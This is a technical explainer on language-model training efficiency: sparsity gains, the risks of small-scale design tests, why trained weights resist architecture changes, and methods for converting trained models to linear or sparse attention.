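During this last phase, MiniMax went from one module that predicts further ahead to three. It copied their starting weights from the main model, because modules with random weights temporarily made the main model worse. It trained only the new modules until their loss settled, then trained everything together. When the model is in use, these modules draft several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass.

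Data accounts for about two thirds of the gains in Patel and Han's experiment, measured on a log scale, and a developer can change its data without changing the architecture. But Patel and Han trained every model from scratch on its own dataset, so a developer who changes the mix two thirds of the way through a run, as MiniMax did, will get only part of that benefit.

Architecture is harder to change because the weights have already adapted to it, as the next section explains. Developers normally choose a model's width and number of experts before training starts. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) suggests enlarging models during training instead, and reports that this saved more compute as the budget rose. If that works at frontier scale, developers will be able to revise some of these choices without starting a new run.

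### The gain from sparsity

Developers usually build some algorithmic gains, such as mixture of experts, into a model from the start. They train the router, which assigns tokens to experts, together with the experts, so each expert comes to suit the tokens it receives.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the gain for the Chinese company Ant Group. They compared mixtures of experts with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and defined

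efficiency leverage = compute of the dense model / compute of the mixture of experts,

when both models reach the same loss. Leverage rose steadily as the share of experts active for each token fell. It also rose with the training budget, so sparsity is another gain that grows with the cluster.

Performance also depends on the size of the experts. A developer can divide the same parameters into a few large experts or many small ones, and Tian and colleagues found that smaller experts worked better, up to a point. MiniMax tested this with two models that each had 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. One had 32 experts and used two per token, while the other had 128 and used eight. After training on 500 billion tokens, the model with smaller experts scored 24.1 per cent on a mathematics test, against 19.6 for the other. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was only 0.4 points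 ahead.

Tian and colleagues predicted from their results that a model with 3.1 per cent of its experts active would be more than seven times as efficient as a dense model at a budget of 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier studies, put the gain from mixtures of experts at only twofold. The gain depends on how sparse the model is and how long it trains, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict.

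Saving seven eighths of the arithmetic would make training less than eight times as fast, because the cluster still has to store every expert and send tokens between them. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that greater sparsity allowed a lower loss at every FLOP budget it examined, but as its title indicates, the design that makes the best use of compute may not be the best for a real cluster. Sparsity may also help only up to a point. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which the benefits declined sharply above 256 experts, the number in both MiniMax-M2 and A.X K2.

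Developers also get most of this gain only once. A company that switches from a dense model to a mixture of experts may need several times less compute for its next run, but most frontier developers already use mixtures of experts, so they can gain only by making these models sparser or better.

### Testing a design on small models

Developers also use the small experiments before a large run to compare architectures. They usually train the old and new designs at several sizes, fit a curve to each, and extend the curves to the size of the planned run. Tian and colleagues did this with more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters.

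When a new design is compared with an old one, each needs training settings that suit it. Otherwise, the new design may lose only because the settings suit the old one. To avoid searching for the best settings at full size, developers work out how they change with scale. For mixtures of experts, Tian and colleagues found that with each tenfold increase in compute, the best batch size grew to about 2.3 times its previous value and the best learning rate fell by about 30 per cent. They fitted these rules to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, then confirmed that the rules still worked at three times that compute.

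They then described the loss L of each design at compute C with a curve of the form

L = α × C^(−β).

A new design with a lower α saves the same factor of compute at every scale, while one with a higher β saves more as the budget grows. Small errors in the measured loss matter a good deal. With the β of 0.093 that Gundlach's team measured for transformers, cutting the reducible loss (the part above the minimum that no model can remove) by 1 per cent has the same effect as using about 11 per cent more compute. Errors in β are worse because their effect grows with scale.

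The last step is to test the prediction on a larger run. Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta used 0.85 billion parameters per token, about a seventh as many as the dense model, but finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on other tests. The predicted gain held up, although a frontier run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 30,000 times larger than the budget they were targeting.

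### When small tests mislead

MiniMax had less success with a change to attention. The compute needed for full attention, the standard kind, grows with the square of the text's length. For an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, the company combined full attention with linear attention, which compresses the preceding tokens into a memory of fixed size. Small versions of this hybrid did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but larger versions were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect several facts.

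In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, writes that MiniMax devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But the team couldn't tell whether the new tests would still predict real performance at an even larger scale, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses, so MiniMax chose full attention for every layer of M2.

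Designs are hard to compare partly because small models can't do the tasks on which they differ. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compared 8-billion-parameter models of different designs after a trillion tokens of training. None had learned to connect even two facts, so ordinary training couldn't show whether linear attention was worse at it. The paper recommends artificial tasks that teach and test one skill at a time.

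Small tests can also miss real gains. The same paper examines Canon layers, which mix each token's vector with those of its neighbours. Most of the gains did not show up at the scale of typical academic experiments, but at 8 billion parameters these layers cut the training tokens needed by about 30 per cent.

MiniMax's experiments for M2 show that the measured effect of changing a model's attention depends heavily on the choice of test. The company tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to the most recent tokens. The altered model scored 85.6 on MMLU, against 85.5 with full attention, and the two tied on mathematics. But on one test of retrieving information from 128,000 tokens of text, the score fell from 90 to 72. Switching partway through pre-training may have caused some of this drop. Sun writes that the model had formed many of its long-range attention patterns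 early on, and that further training could hardly change them.

A later MiniMax design did better. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps standard attention but applies it only to selected parts of the earlier text. A small added component scores blocks of 128 tokens, and the model attends to 16 of them, or at most 2,048 tokens. A 109-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with this method on 3 trillion tokens matched a model with full attention. With a million tokens of context, it used 1/28 as much attention compute per token and generated text 7.6 times as fast. MiniMax has since used the method in a released model, M3.

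That saving helps much less in pre-training, where most texts are short. Comparing tokens in attention took only about 2 per cent of the compute in Beam's pre-training, so even eliminating this step would hardly have shortened the run. The saving helps mainly in reasoning training on long solutions and in serving users, where it could free chips for other work.

Testing new algorithms also takes up part of the cluster. Sun notes that experiments on harder tasks need far more compute to give a clear result, and that an experiment run on last month's data may give the opposite result on this month's. If the best new ideas help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, a developer waiting for a bigger cluster will also be slower to find them.

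## Why trained weights do not fit a changed architecture

Most changes to a model's architecture have to wait for a new run because training adjusts the weights to one particular computation. The effect of each weight depends on the other weights it is used with. Suppose an engineer swaps two of the 8,192 units inside a feed-forward layer of the small transformer described earlier. The model computes exactly what it did before if the engineer moves both the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit. But if the engineer moves only the incoming weights, the layer multiplies each unit's result by the other unit's outgoing weights and produces the wrong output, even though it still contains all the same numbers.

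Layers depend on each other in the same way. Training adjusts them all together, so each layer adapts to the residual stream that earlier layers produce. Another training run could arrange the same information differently, and a layer moved from one model to the other would then compute nonsense.

### Full and linear attention

In full attention, the output for token t is

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(sₜᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sₜⱼ) and sₜᵢ = qₜ · kᵢ / √d.

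Here qₜ is token t's query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, and d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The sums run over token t and all earlier tokens. This way of turning the match scores sₜᵢ into proportions wₜᵢ is called softmax.

Full attention has to keep every earlier key and value. Linear attention avoids this by replacing exp(s) with a product φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a function applied to queries and keys separately. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, give the usual form, which also drops the division:

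oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(qₜ)) = Sₜ φ(qₜ), where Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ.

The matrix Sₜ is the layer's fixed-size memory, and each new token adds something to it.

Suppose a token's match scores with two stored tokens are 0 and 3, and their values are 0 and 10. Softmax gives the second token exp(3) / (exp(0) + exp(3)), or about 95 per cent of the total, so the layer returns about 9.5. A simple linear replacement for exp(s) is 1 + s, the start of the series

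exp(s) = 1 + s + s²/2 + …,

which Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taylor-Calibrate*, use to relate the two kinds of attention. With 1 + s, the second token gets 4 / (1 + 4), or 80 per cent, and the layer returns 8. Without the division it returns 40.

The error is much larger when the layer must pick out one token among many. Suppose one token has a score of 8 and a value of 10, while 99 others have scores and values of 0. Softmax returns 9.7, but the linear version returns only 0.8, even with the division. A trained linear layer can do better than this crude replacement, but a linear layer using only the old weights can't weight one token as heavily as softmax does.

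### How errors spread

The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so returning 8 instead of 9.5 leaves the stream 1.5 too low. Suppose a unit in the next feed-forward layer returns the amount by which its input exceeds 9, or zero if it doesn't. With the original attention it would return about 0.5, but now it returns zero. Later layers compute their queries, keys and values from the altered stream, so even unchanged layers start to produce wrong outputs.

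With linear attention, errors also enter the memory. If each stored value is off by eᵢ, the output for token t is off by

Σᵢ eᵢ (φ(kᵢ) · φ(qₜ)).

Full attention divides the attention weights by their sum so that they add up to one, which means errors in the values can't shift the output by more than the largest error. Without that division, errors can accumulate as the text gets longer. The replacement layer's memory also mixes all the tokens together, so the layer can't exclude a bad entry later.

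When a model generates text, a wrong word becomes part of the text it continues from and changes its memory again. Raje and colleagues found that converted models could do well on short tests but fall into repetition or unrelated prose in long answers.

Newer kinds of linear attention let the memory fade. Gated DeltaNet, which several recent models use, updates it by the rule

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ.

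The number αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the memory survives each new token. The number βₜ sets how much the new value replaces what the memory already held for a similar key. Both are calculated by small added components called gates, for which the old model has no weights. Under the rule that Zhou and colleagues propose, if an attention head looked back 700 tokens on average, the memory should halve over that distance, which requires an αₜ of about 0.999. With an αₜ of 0.9, it would halve in fewer than seven tokens.

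Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when a developer copies the old attention weights into Gated DeltaNet layers and leaves the new gates at their default settings. They tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, before any further training:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Average on 12 short tests | RULER (finding information in long text) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7 | 94.0 |
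| Three quarters of layers keep full attention | 59.9 | 42.3 |
| The same, with the new layers' output switched off | 64.8 | 61.6 |
| Half of layers keep full attention | 36.2 | 0.2 |

The model did better with nothing in place of the lost attention layers than with their old weights in a new computation.

Even a milder change can lower a model's scores. *AdaSplash-2* (2026) reports that replacing softmax with entmax in a billion-parameter model cut its average score on nine tests from 53.0 to 42.2 before any retraining. Entmax is similar to softmax but can give weak matches a share of exactly zero.

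### Changes that leave the function intact

Some changes avoid this damage because the altered model computes exactly the same function as the old one at the moment of change. The simplest is an extra layer. If x is the residual stream, g(x) is what the new layer computes and W is its output matrix, the stream becomes

y = x + W g(x).

If W starts at zero, then y = x, and the rest of the model behaves as before. The new layer can still learn, because the update to W depends on g(x), which isn't zero. The weights inside g start to change one step later, once W is no longer zero.

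Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, proved that developers can enlarge a transformer in six ways, including adding attention heads and widening the residual stream, without changing its function. Widening the stream requires an extra correction because normalisation divides each vector by its root mean square, which adding zeros lowers. When the width grows from h to H, they therefore multiply the normalisation weights by √(h/H). Their proofs do not cover how well the larger model learns afterwards.

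Developers can also turn a dense model into a mixture of experts, which researchers call upcycling. They copy the feed-forward layer f into several identical experts. If the router gives each chosen expert i a proportion pᵢ, the output is

Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(x) = f(x) × Σᵢ pᵢ,

which equals f(x) if the proportions add up to one. *EMO* (2026) states this result for equal proportions, but it holds for any that add up to one. If the router instead divides its proportions equally among eight experts and the model uses only two, the output is a quarter of what it should be until the developer rescales it.

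The experts can also be smaller than the original layer. *Marco-MoE* (2026) describes cutting the feed-forward layer into N slices whose outputs add up to the original layer's output. If all the slices are active and each slice's output is scaled by 1/N, multiplying the sum by N restores the original output. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a sparse version, in which engineers cut the layer in half, copy each half, and copy the router's weights so that every token goes to one copy of each half.

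To widen a feed-forward layer, a developer can duplicate a unit and halve its outgoing weight. If the unit's value is h and the outgoing weight is a, then

a × h = (a/2) × h + (a/2) × h.

But the two copies receive identical updates, so they stay identical unless the developer makes them slightly different. Copied experts can diverge because the router can send them different tokens, but *Marco-MoE* notes that they struggle to specialise because they all start with the same weights. Making the experts slightly different at the start helps them specialise but also disturbs what the dense model had learned. *SPRI* (2026), which studies upcycling with little training data, found that the earlier methods all did worse than further training of the original dense model.

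### What survives each change

The table shows what a developer can keep when making one change at a time.

| Change | Which weights survive | Does the function survive? | What the model must relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context window | All | On short texts, if the position encoding stays the same | How to use distant tokens |
| Added layers | All | Yes, if the new layers' output starts at zero | A use for the new layers |
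| Dense layer to experts | All, with the feed-forward weights copied | Yes, with correctly scaled routing | Routing and differences between experts |
| Attention heads that share keys and values | All but the keys and values, which need merging | No, unless the merged heads were already the same | Queries that suit the shared keys |
| Sparse attention | All | Approximately, if the skipped tokens had little influence | Which tokens to select |
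| Linear attention | All outside attention; many attention weights as a starting point | No | The new gates, and recall from a fixed memory |
| New tokeniser | Most inner weights; embeddings of shared tokens | No | New embeddings, and text cut up differently |
| Greater width | All | Yes, with duplicated units or zero outputs | Different roles for the new units |
| Recurrence in depth | All | Yes, if a gate starts by ignoring the extra passes | How to use repeated passes |

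Developers let attention heads share keys and values to save memory. In the 109-billion-parameter design that Lai and colleagues tested, 64 query heads share four sets of keys and values, 16 heads to a set. If a developer averages 16 separately trained sets into one, the queries no longer match the keys they were trained with.

Sparse attention keeps softmax and the old weights but skips some tokens. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) cites a study in which the strongest 20 per cent of attention links made up only 70 per cent of the total attention, so a strict selection can discard much of the attention. *SSA* (2025) measures the change as the divergence between the model's predictions with full and with sparse attention, which is zero only if the predictions are identical. Sparse attention changes nothing when the text is short enough for the model to select every token.

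Changing the tokeniser affects both the input and output layers of the model. Row 1,000 of the embedding table represents token number 1,000, which can be a different piece of text in a new vocabulary. A developer can match up the rows for tokens that appear in both vocabularies, but the old model was not trained on the new tokens or the new way of dividing words.

Recurrence in depth means running the same layers several times before producing an answer. *UpLoop* (2026) describes adding it to a trained mixture of experts with about 7 billion parameters. The three-pass version did better than the version without loops on all 17 tests, so a developer can make even this change without training again from scratch.

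### When the old weights are no use

Developers sometimes restart training because they have no good way to use the old weights. In other cases they could use them, but expect a fresh run to end with a better model.

Every change in the table leaves some of the old weights useful. Even with linear attention, Raje and colleagues kept the old model's embeddings, feed-forward layers, normalisation and output weights, and used its attention weights as a starting point. In the small transformer described earlier, attention holds only about a third of each layer's parameters.

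But developers often change many things at once. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a 125-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen Team, less than a third the size of its 397-billion-parameter predecessor. It has a residual stream with four branches and a new table of embeddings for short sequences of tokens. The growth methods above only add parameters, so they can't map the larger model onto this smaller one. The developer would have to decide what to discard and then repair the result.

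Adapting the old weights may also not be worth the effort. Qwen's new model used about a ninth of its predecessor's training compute, yet it did better on eight of fourteen tests and scored at most 2.6 points lower on the other six. Old weights are worth no more than it would cost to train a new model to the same performance, and better methods keep reducing that cost.

SK Telecom's restart for A.X K2 is harder to classify. The company could have copied some of the old experts to get the extra ones, but changing how the layers normalise their inputs would have disrupted the function the old model computed. It probably did not have to restart, and may have expected a fresh run to give a better model.

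### When a fresh run would end better

Training from scratch may produce a better model than converting a trained one, because the architecture affects what each layer learns. In a hybrid model trained from scratch, the few layers with full attention can learn to do most of the long-range retrieval, whereas a converted model starts with its retrieval skills in whichever layers learned them during the original training.

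Evenly spaced full-attention layers work well in hybrids trained from scratch. But when Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) converted two trained models with about 3 billion parameters in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, testing each layer to choose which ones should keep full attention gave consistently better retrieval than spacing them evenly. The choice of layers hardly matters for short questions, because a converted model with a single full-attention layer answered these nearly as well as the original.

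The best training settings also depend on the architecture. The Qwen Team found that its new design and optimiser together worked best with a higher learning rate and a larger batch. A model converted to a new architecture has done most of its training with settings chosen for the old one.

A new design can also learn more from the same text. The Qwen Team pre-trained 25-billion-parameter models with different kinds of attention on 480 billion tokens each. The version with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8 on nine tests, against 49.9 for full attention. A conversion designed only to reproduce the old model would miss this gain. But the team didn't convert the full-attention model, so the experiment doesn't show whether conversion would have done worse.

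Lai and colleagues trained two models with MiniMax's sparse attention, each on 3 trillion tokens in total. One used sparse attention almost from the start. They trained the other with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then converted it to sparse attention for the last 400 billion.

| Test | Original design | Converted | Sparse from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
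| TriviaQA (facts) | 66.0 | 67.7 | 65.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| RULER, 8,000 tokens (retrieval) | 79.8 | 77.2 | 84.2 |
| EgoSchema (video) | 29.6 | 25.8 | 37.6 |

The fresh model scored higher than the converted one on 24 of 30 tests and lower on five. Its lead was clearest on images and video. On the 16 text-only tests, it scored higher on ten and lower on five, with one tie.

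These results favour a fresh run but are not conclusive. The fresh model also did better than the original full-attention design on most tests, although the two had almost the same prediction error throughout training. Some of the differences may therefore be due to chance. The converted model was slightly better at predicting text from three of four sets of agent tasks.

Whether upcycling helps also depends on how long the developer keeps training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier OLMoE experiment to explain why the Allen Institute for AI trains its mixtures of experts from scratch. In that experiment, researchers converted a dense model, already trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a mixture of experts. The converted model led at first, but one trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens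 and moved ahead at around 600 billion. OLMoE's full training plan was 5 trillion tokens, so the converted model would have led for only about a tenth of it.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to upcycling, because the dense model lacked a normalisation step and used an initialisation that made the converted model less stable. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) cites an older study in which a fresh run needed as much as 120 per cent of the dense model's tokens to catch up. Its own results suggest that upcycling saves less as models get larger and the original training gets longer, which would favour training from scratch if it holds for frontier models.

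Copying only some of the old weights may narrow the gap. *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) gave part of each copied expert new random weights. After some training, these models outperformed the other upcycled models and improved at about the same rate as models trained from scratch. This suggests that part of the disadvantage came from starting with identical experts rather than from reusing old weights.

The small model in *AdaSplash-2* also recovered quickly. After 2 billion tokens of further training, its average score was already above that of the original softmax model. At 60 billion tokens in total, it was roughly level with models trained from scratch with either function. This is good evidence that a model can adapt to a mild change, though one that has trained on trillions of tokens may adapt less easily, as MiniMax found with M2's long-range attention.

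Training a new architecture from scratch can be worse than converting a trained model later. *SSA* argues that sparse attention gives a model less to learn from at each step, because each query uses only the selected keys. A developer might do better to train with full attention first, so that the model learns from all the keys, and then switch to sparse attention.

The Qwen Team combined the two approaches. It trained its new model from the start with Gated DeltaNet layers, but kept full attention in every fourth layer. It converted the full-attention layers to sparse attention later, during continued pre-training on texts of 256,000 tokens. For this conversion, it first trained only the new selection component, on about 2 billion tokens, and then the whole model.

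## Converting a trained model to a new architecture

The Qwen Team's conversion changed only every fourth layer. Other researchers have replaced most of the attention in a trained model, and several did so with less than a thousandth of the text used to pre-train it. These conversions are the main evidence that a new architecture doesn't require starting pre-training again.

### The usual recipe

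Most conversions to linear attention rely on distillation, in which one model (the student) trains to match the outputs of another (the teacher). The teacher is the original model, and the student is a copy with some parts replaced. The full recipe has four steps:

1. Engineers copy every weight that still fits, including the old query, key and value weights. The new gates have no old counterpart, so they start at default values.
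2. They train each new layer separately to give the same output as the layer it replaces. The rest of the model stays frozen.
3. They train the whole student on ordinary text, so that its probabilities for the next token match the teacher's.
4. The student writes its own text, and training moves its probabilities at each position towards those the teacher would have given. Researchers call this on-policy distillation.

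In the version that Raje and colleagues use, step 3 minimises

Σ P_T(y) × ln(P_T(y) / P_S(y))

at each position, and step 4 minimises

Σ P_S(y) × ln(P_S(y) / P_T(y)).

P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the sums run over every token y on the model's list. Suppose the teacher gives an off-topic word a probability of 0.001, the student gives it 0.1, and both give the remaining probability to the same sensible word. The first measure is then about 0.10 and the second about 0.37. Step 4 therefore penalises the student more heavily for giving too much probability to a word that the teacher would almost never use.

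The choice of text probably matters more than the formula. Ordinary text doesn't contain the student's own mistakes, so step 3 can't train it to recover from them. If a student had a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of making an error it couldn't recover from, it would complete 99 per cent of 100-token answers without such an error, but only 4 per cent of 32,000-token solutions. A converted reasoning model can therefore do well on short tests and still fail on most long problems.

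### Recovering retrieval and reasoning

Raje and colleagues applied their September 2026 method, On-Policy Attention Linearization (OPAL), to two small reasoning models with 36 attention layers each, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL. They kept full attention in every fourth layer and replaced it with Gated DeltaNet, the linear attention described earlier, in the other 27.

Training took about 3 billion tokens. Aligning the new layers used 100 million, and distillation on ordinary text used another 900 million, a third of them in texts of 32,000 tokens. The student models generated the remaining 2 billion themselves. The researchers started with outputs of only 512 tokens, doubled this length whenever the gap between student and teacher stopped shrinking, and moved to harder mathematics problems as training went on.

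| Test | Qwen3-4B | Converted | MiMo-7B-RL | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, texts up to 32,000 tokens | 99.9 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3 | 83.2 | 80.2 | 84.8 |
| MATH-500 (harder problems) | 96.4 | 92.0 | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition), one attempt | 73.8 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| AIME 2024, solved within eight attempts | 86.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
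| AIME 2025, one attempt | 63.7 | 40.4 | 67.9 | 47.5 |
| Average of eight mathematics scores | 81.1 | 67.6 | 77.3 | 72.2 |

Average retrieval scores recovered completely, and the students kept 83 and 93 per cent of their teachers' average mathematics scores. The losses were largest on the hardest problems and may be somewhat larger than the table suggests, because the converted MiMo scored only 59.6 on AIME 2024 in another comparison in the same paper. On short tests of common sense and knowledge, the students kept 87 and 94 per cent of their teachers' scores.

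AIME scores were still rising when training stopped, so a longer conversion might have closed more of the gap. MATH-500 scores levelled off much earlier.

To check whether the student's own text made the difference, Raje and colleagues also trained the partly converted Qwen3-4B on 400 million more tokens from different sources. It scored 33.3 on AIME 2024 with its own text, 17.1 with ordinary text and 17.5 with solutions written by the teacher. Better text alone hardly helped, which supports the idea that the student has to practise recovering from its own errors.

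Earlier conversions did much worse on the same tests:

| Converted model | Share of teacher's retrieval score | Share of teacher's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | 0.1% | 21.6% |
| Llamba-3B | 0.8% | 47.0% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| HypeNet-5B | 58.0% | 10.9% |
| OPAL, from Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 83.4% |
| OPAL, from MiMo-7B-RL | 100.7% | 93.4% |

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the conversions started from different teachers, and QRWKV6 and Llamba kept no full-attention layers, which makes retrieval much harder. HypeNet-5B, however, also started from Qwen3-4B and kept a quarter of the full-attention layers. Its developers converted it without Qwen3-4B's long-reasoning mode, so Raje and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-4B in ordinary mode. HypeNet-5B scored 11.8 on MATH-500, against 85.4 for the original.

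### HALO and the loss of post-training

*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HypeNet. The paper's method, HALO, follows the first three steps of the recipe and then fine-tunes the model on longer texts. It uses 2.3 billion tokens, while the earlier methods listed in the paper used between 7 billion and 400 billion.

Chen and colleagues chose which layers should keep full attention by replacing one layer at a time and testing the result. Each layer's importance was roughly

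loss in retrieval / loss in common-sense reasoning,

with both losses measured from the best score that any single replacement achieved. They kept full attention in the quarter of layers with the highest ratios. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 128,000 tokens of text, this gave a retrieval score of 79.9, against 61.9 with evenly spaced layers. The original model scored only 38.6, because HALO also changes how the model encodes the positions of tokens, which helps it with texts longer than those it trained on.

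These tests hide one item in a long text. Raje and colleagues added tests in which the model has to find the right item among several similar ones. HypeNet-5B scored 88 to 96 per cent with a single item but 28 to 37 per cent with several, so the single-item tests made its memory look better than it was.

Chen and colleagues warn that their conversion may weaken the instruction-following and alignment behaviour a model gained in post-training. They distilled on web text, which contains few of the situations post-training covers, and they consider this a shortcoming of all existing conversions to hybrid models. HypeNet scores poorly on mathematics, which suggests the problem is serious.

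OPAL later reduced it by giving the student instructions and reasoning problems to answer while the post-trained teacher supervises. But Raje and colleagues tested only common sense, knowledge, retrieval and mathematics. A student could match its teacher on all of these and still answer dangerous requests that the teacher would refuse, so a developer would at least have to repeat the safety tests.

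### Starting closer to the old model

A conversion needs fewer tokens if the new layers start with sensible settings. *Taylor-Calibrate* (June 2026), by Zhou and colleagues, chooses these settings by measuring the old layers' attention. It sets the memory's rate of decay, discussed earlier, and how strongly each new token writes to memory. Write strength starts near 0.7 for attention heads that usually focus on a few tokens and near 0.3 for heads that spread their attention widely. A short alignment step then adjusts each new layer to match the one it replaces.

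The calculated settings and the alignment are both necessary. Zhou and colleagues reported the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of a converted 3-billion-parameter model before full distillation. It was about 37,000 with copied weights alone, 22,500 with the calculated settings, 2,000 with alignment alone and 424 with both. Even the best version was close to useless at this stage, averaging 32.1 on short tests, but it was a much better starting point for distillation.

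After 100 million tokens of training, versions of Qwen3-8B with the new settings averaged 66.5 to 67.4 on short tests, depending on which layers kept full attention. Versions with the default settings averaged 39.8 to 49.4, and the original model scored 70.7. Across several models, the new settings cut the tokens needed to reach a given quality by a factor of 4.9 to 9.2.

The advantage shrank with more training. At 700 million tokens, the two versions of Qwen3-8B with evenly spaced full attention averaged 70.0 and 69.4. On RULER, the long-text test, the better start still led 76.7 to 60.4, but it trailed 57.2 to 66.1 when different layers kept full attention. All four RULER scores are well below the original model's 94.0. A smaller model reached its teacher's range on RULER after more than 20,000 training steps, so recovering retrieval seems to require a longer conversion.

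Researchers can also convert individual attention heads instead of whole layers. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified the heads in Qwen3-1.7B that matter most for retrieval and kept full attention only for those. With the same training, a hybrid with one full-attention head for every seven linear ones did about as well on long texts as a layer-by-layer hybrid with one full-attention layer for every three linear ones. A separate version, tuned further and trained on 15 billion tokens, came close to Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model of about the same size, at finding items in very long texts.

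Some models hardly need retraining. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ET*, converted two image classifiers by solving directly for the new parameters, and lost at most 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. But a classifier gives only one answer, so its errors can't build up as they do when a model writes a long solution.

### Sparse attention in very large models

The conversions to linear attention described so far all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The best evidence from much larger models concerns sparse attention, which is a smaller change.

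*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a conversion in a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for general use. The engineers started from a finished base model with a context window of 128,000 tokens and added a small component, the indexer, which scores every earlier token. Full-strength attention then covers only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is about 1.6 per cent of the earlier tokens at the end of a 128,000-token text.

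The conversion had two stages. In the first, the model kept full attention, and the engineers froze all its weights while they trained the indexer to predict where the attention went. This took 1,000 steps of 16 texts each, or 2.1 billion tokens. In the second, they switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps of 480 texts each, or 943.7 billion tokens. They did not need a separate teacher because most of the original calculation was still in place.

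DeepSeek then gave the new base model the same post-training as the old one. The two finished models scored about the same on standard tests and in blind comparisons by users. On one independent test of reasoning over long texts, the sparse model scored four points higher. This is strong evidence that developers can change a large model's attention mechanism without losing its abilities, although DeepSeek did have to repeat the post-training.

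*GLM-5* (2026) reports a similar conversion by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, with far less training. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. After mid-training, the team trained an indexer on 2.8 billion tokens and then the whole model on 20 billion, about 1/47 of the tokens DeepSeek used in its second stage. At a context length of 128,000 tokens, the sparse model did better than the original on two of four tests, equalled it on one, and scored 63.0 against the original's 66.3 on the fourth. After the same fine-tuning, the two versions did equally well.

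Zhipu had also tried linear attention, on a model with 9 billion parameters. The team kept full attention in half of the layers and trained for 190 billion tokens, more than 60 times as many as OPAL used.

| Version of GLM-9B | RULER, 64,000 tokens | RULER, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 | 75.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| Simplified linear attention | 81.8 | 67.0 |
| Sliding window, evenly spaced layers | 65.9 | 44.9 |
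| Sliding window, layers chosen by search | 83.7 | 69.6 |

The simplified version left out the gates so nearly all of its attention weights could come from the original model. It did better than Gated DeltaNet and beat the original model on one test of learning from examples, but lost 8.3 points on the longest retrieval test. The team concluded that these methods inevitably lose some detail when a developer adds them to a trained model, even if half the layers keep full attention.

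OPAL's complete recovery of retrieval doesn't necessarily contradict this. Its tests stopped at 32,000 tokens and were simpler than the full RULER set. Zhipu also used an older distillation method that doesn't train on the student's own text. These results don't show whether on-policy distillation would close the gap at 128,000 tokens or in a much larger model.

Sparse attention can lower a converted model's accuracy, so *GLM-5* overstates its case in calling it "lossless by construction". In a smaller Zhipu model, training only the indexer cut the RULER score at 128,000 tokens from 79.2 to 71.4, presumably because the indexer skipped some tokens that the model needed. Training on another 150 billion tokens brought the score to within 0.35 points of the original.

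### Larger models, experts and tokenisers

HypeNet, the model produced by HALO, is about 10 per cent larger than the model it was converted from, partly because of added output gates, which control how much of each layer's result reaches the rest of the model. When Chen and colleagues left these gates out of the linear layers, average retrieval at 64,000 tokens fell from 90.6 to 81.3. A conversion of 2.3 billion tokens was therefore enough to make the added gates useful, but this is little evidence of what would happen if a model doubled in size.

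When a dense model is converted into a mixture of experts, it takes longer to tell whether the conversion was worthwhile, because the aim is to exceed the old model rather than match it. In the OLMoE experiment described earlier, a mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with the converted model after about 30 per cent as many tokens as had gone into the dense model. Conversion was better only for a developer who planned to stop training before then.

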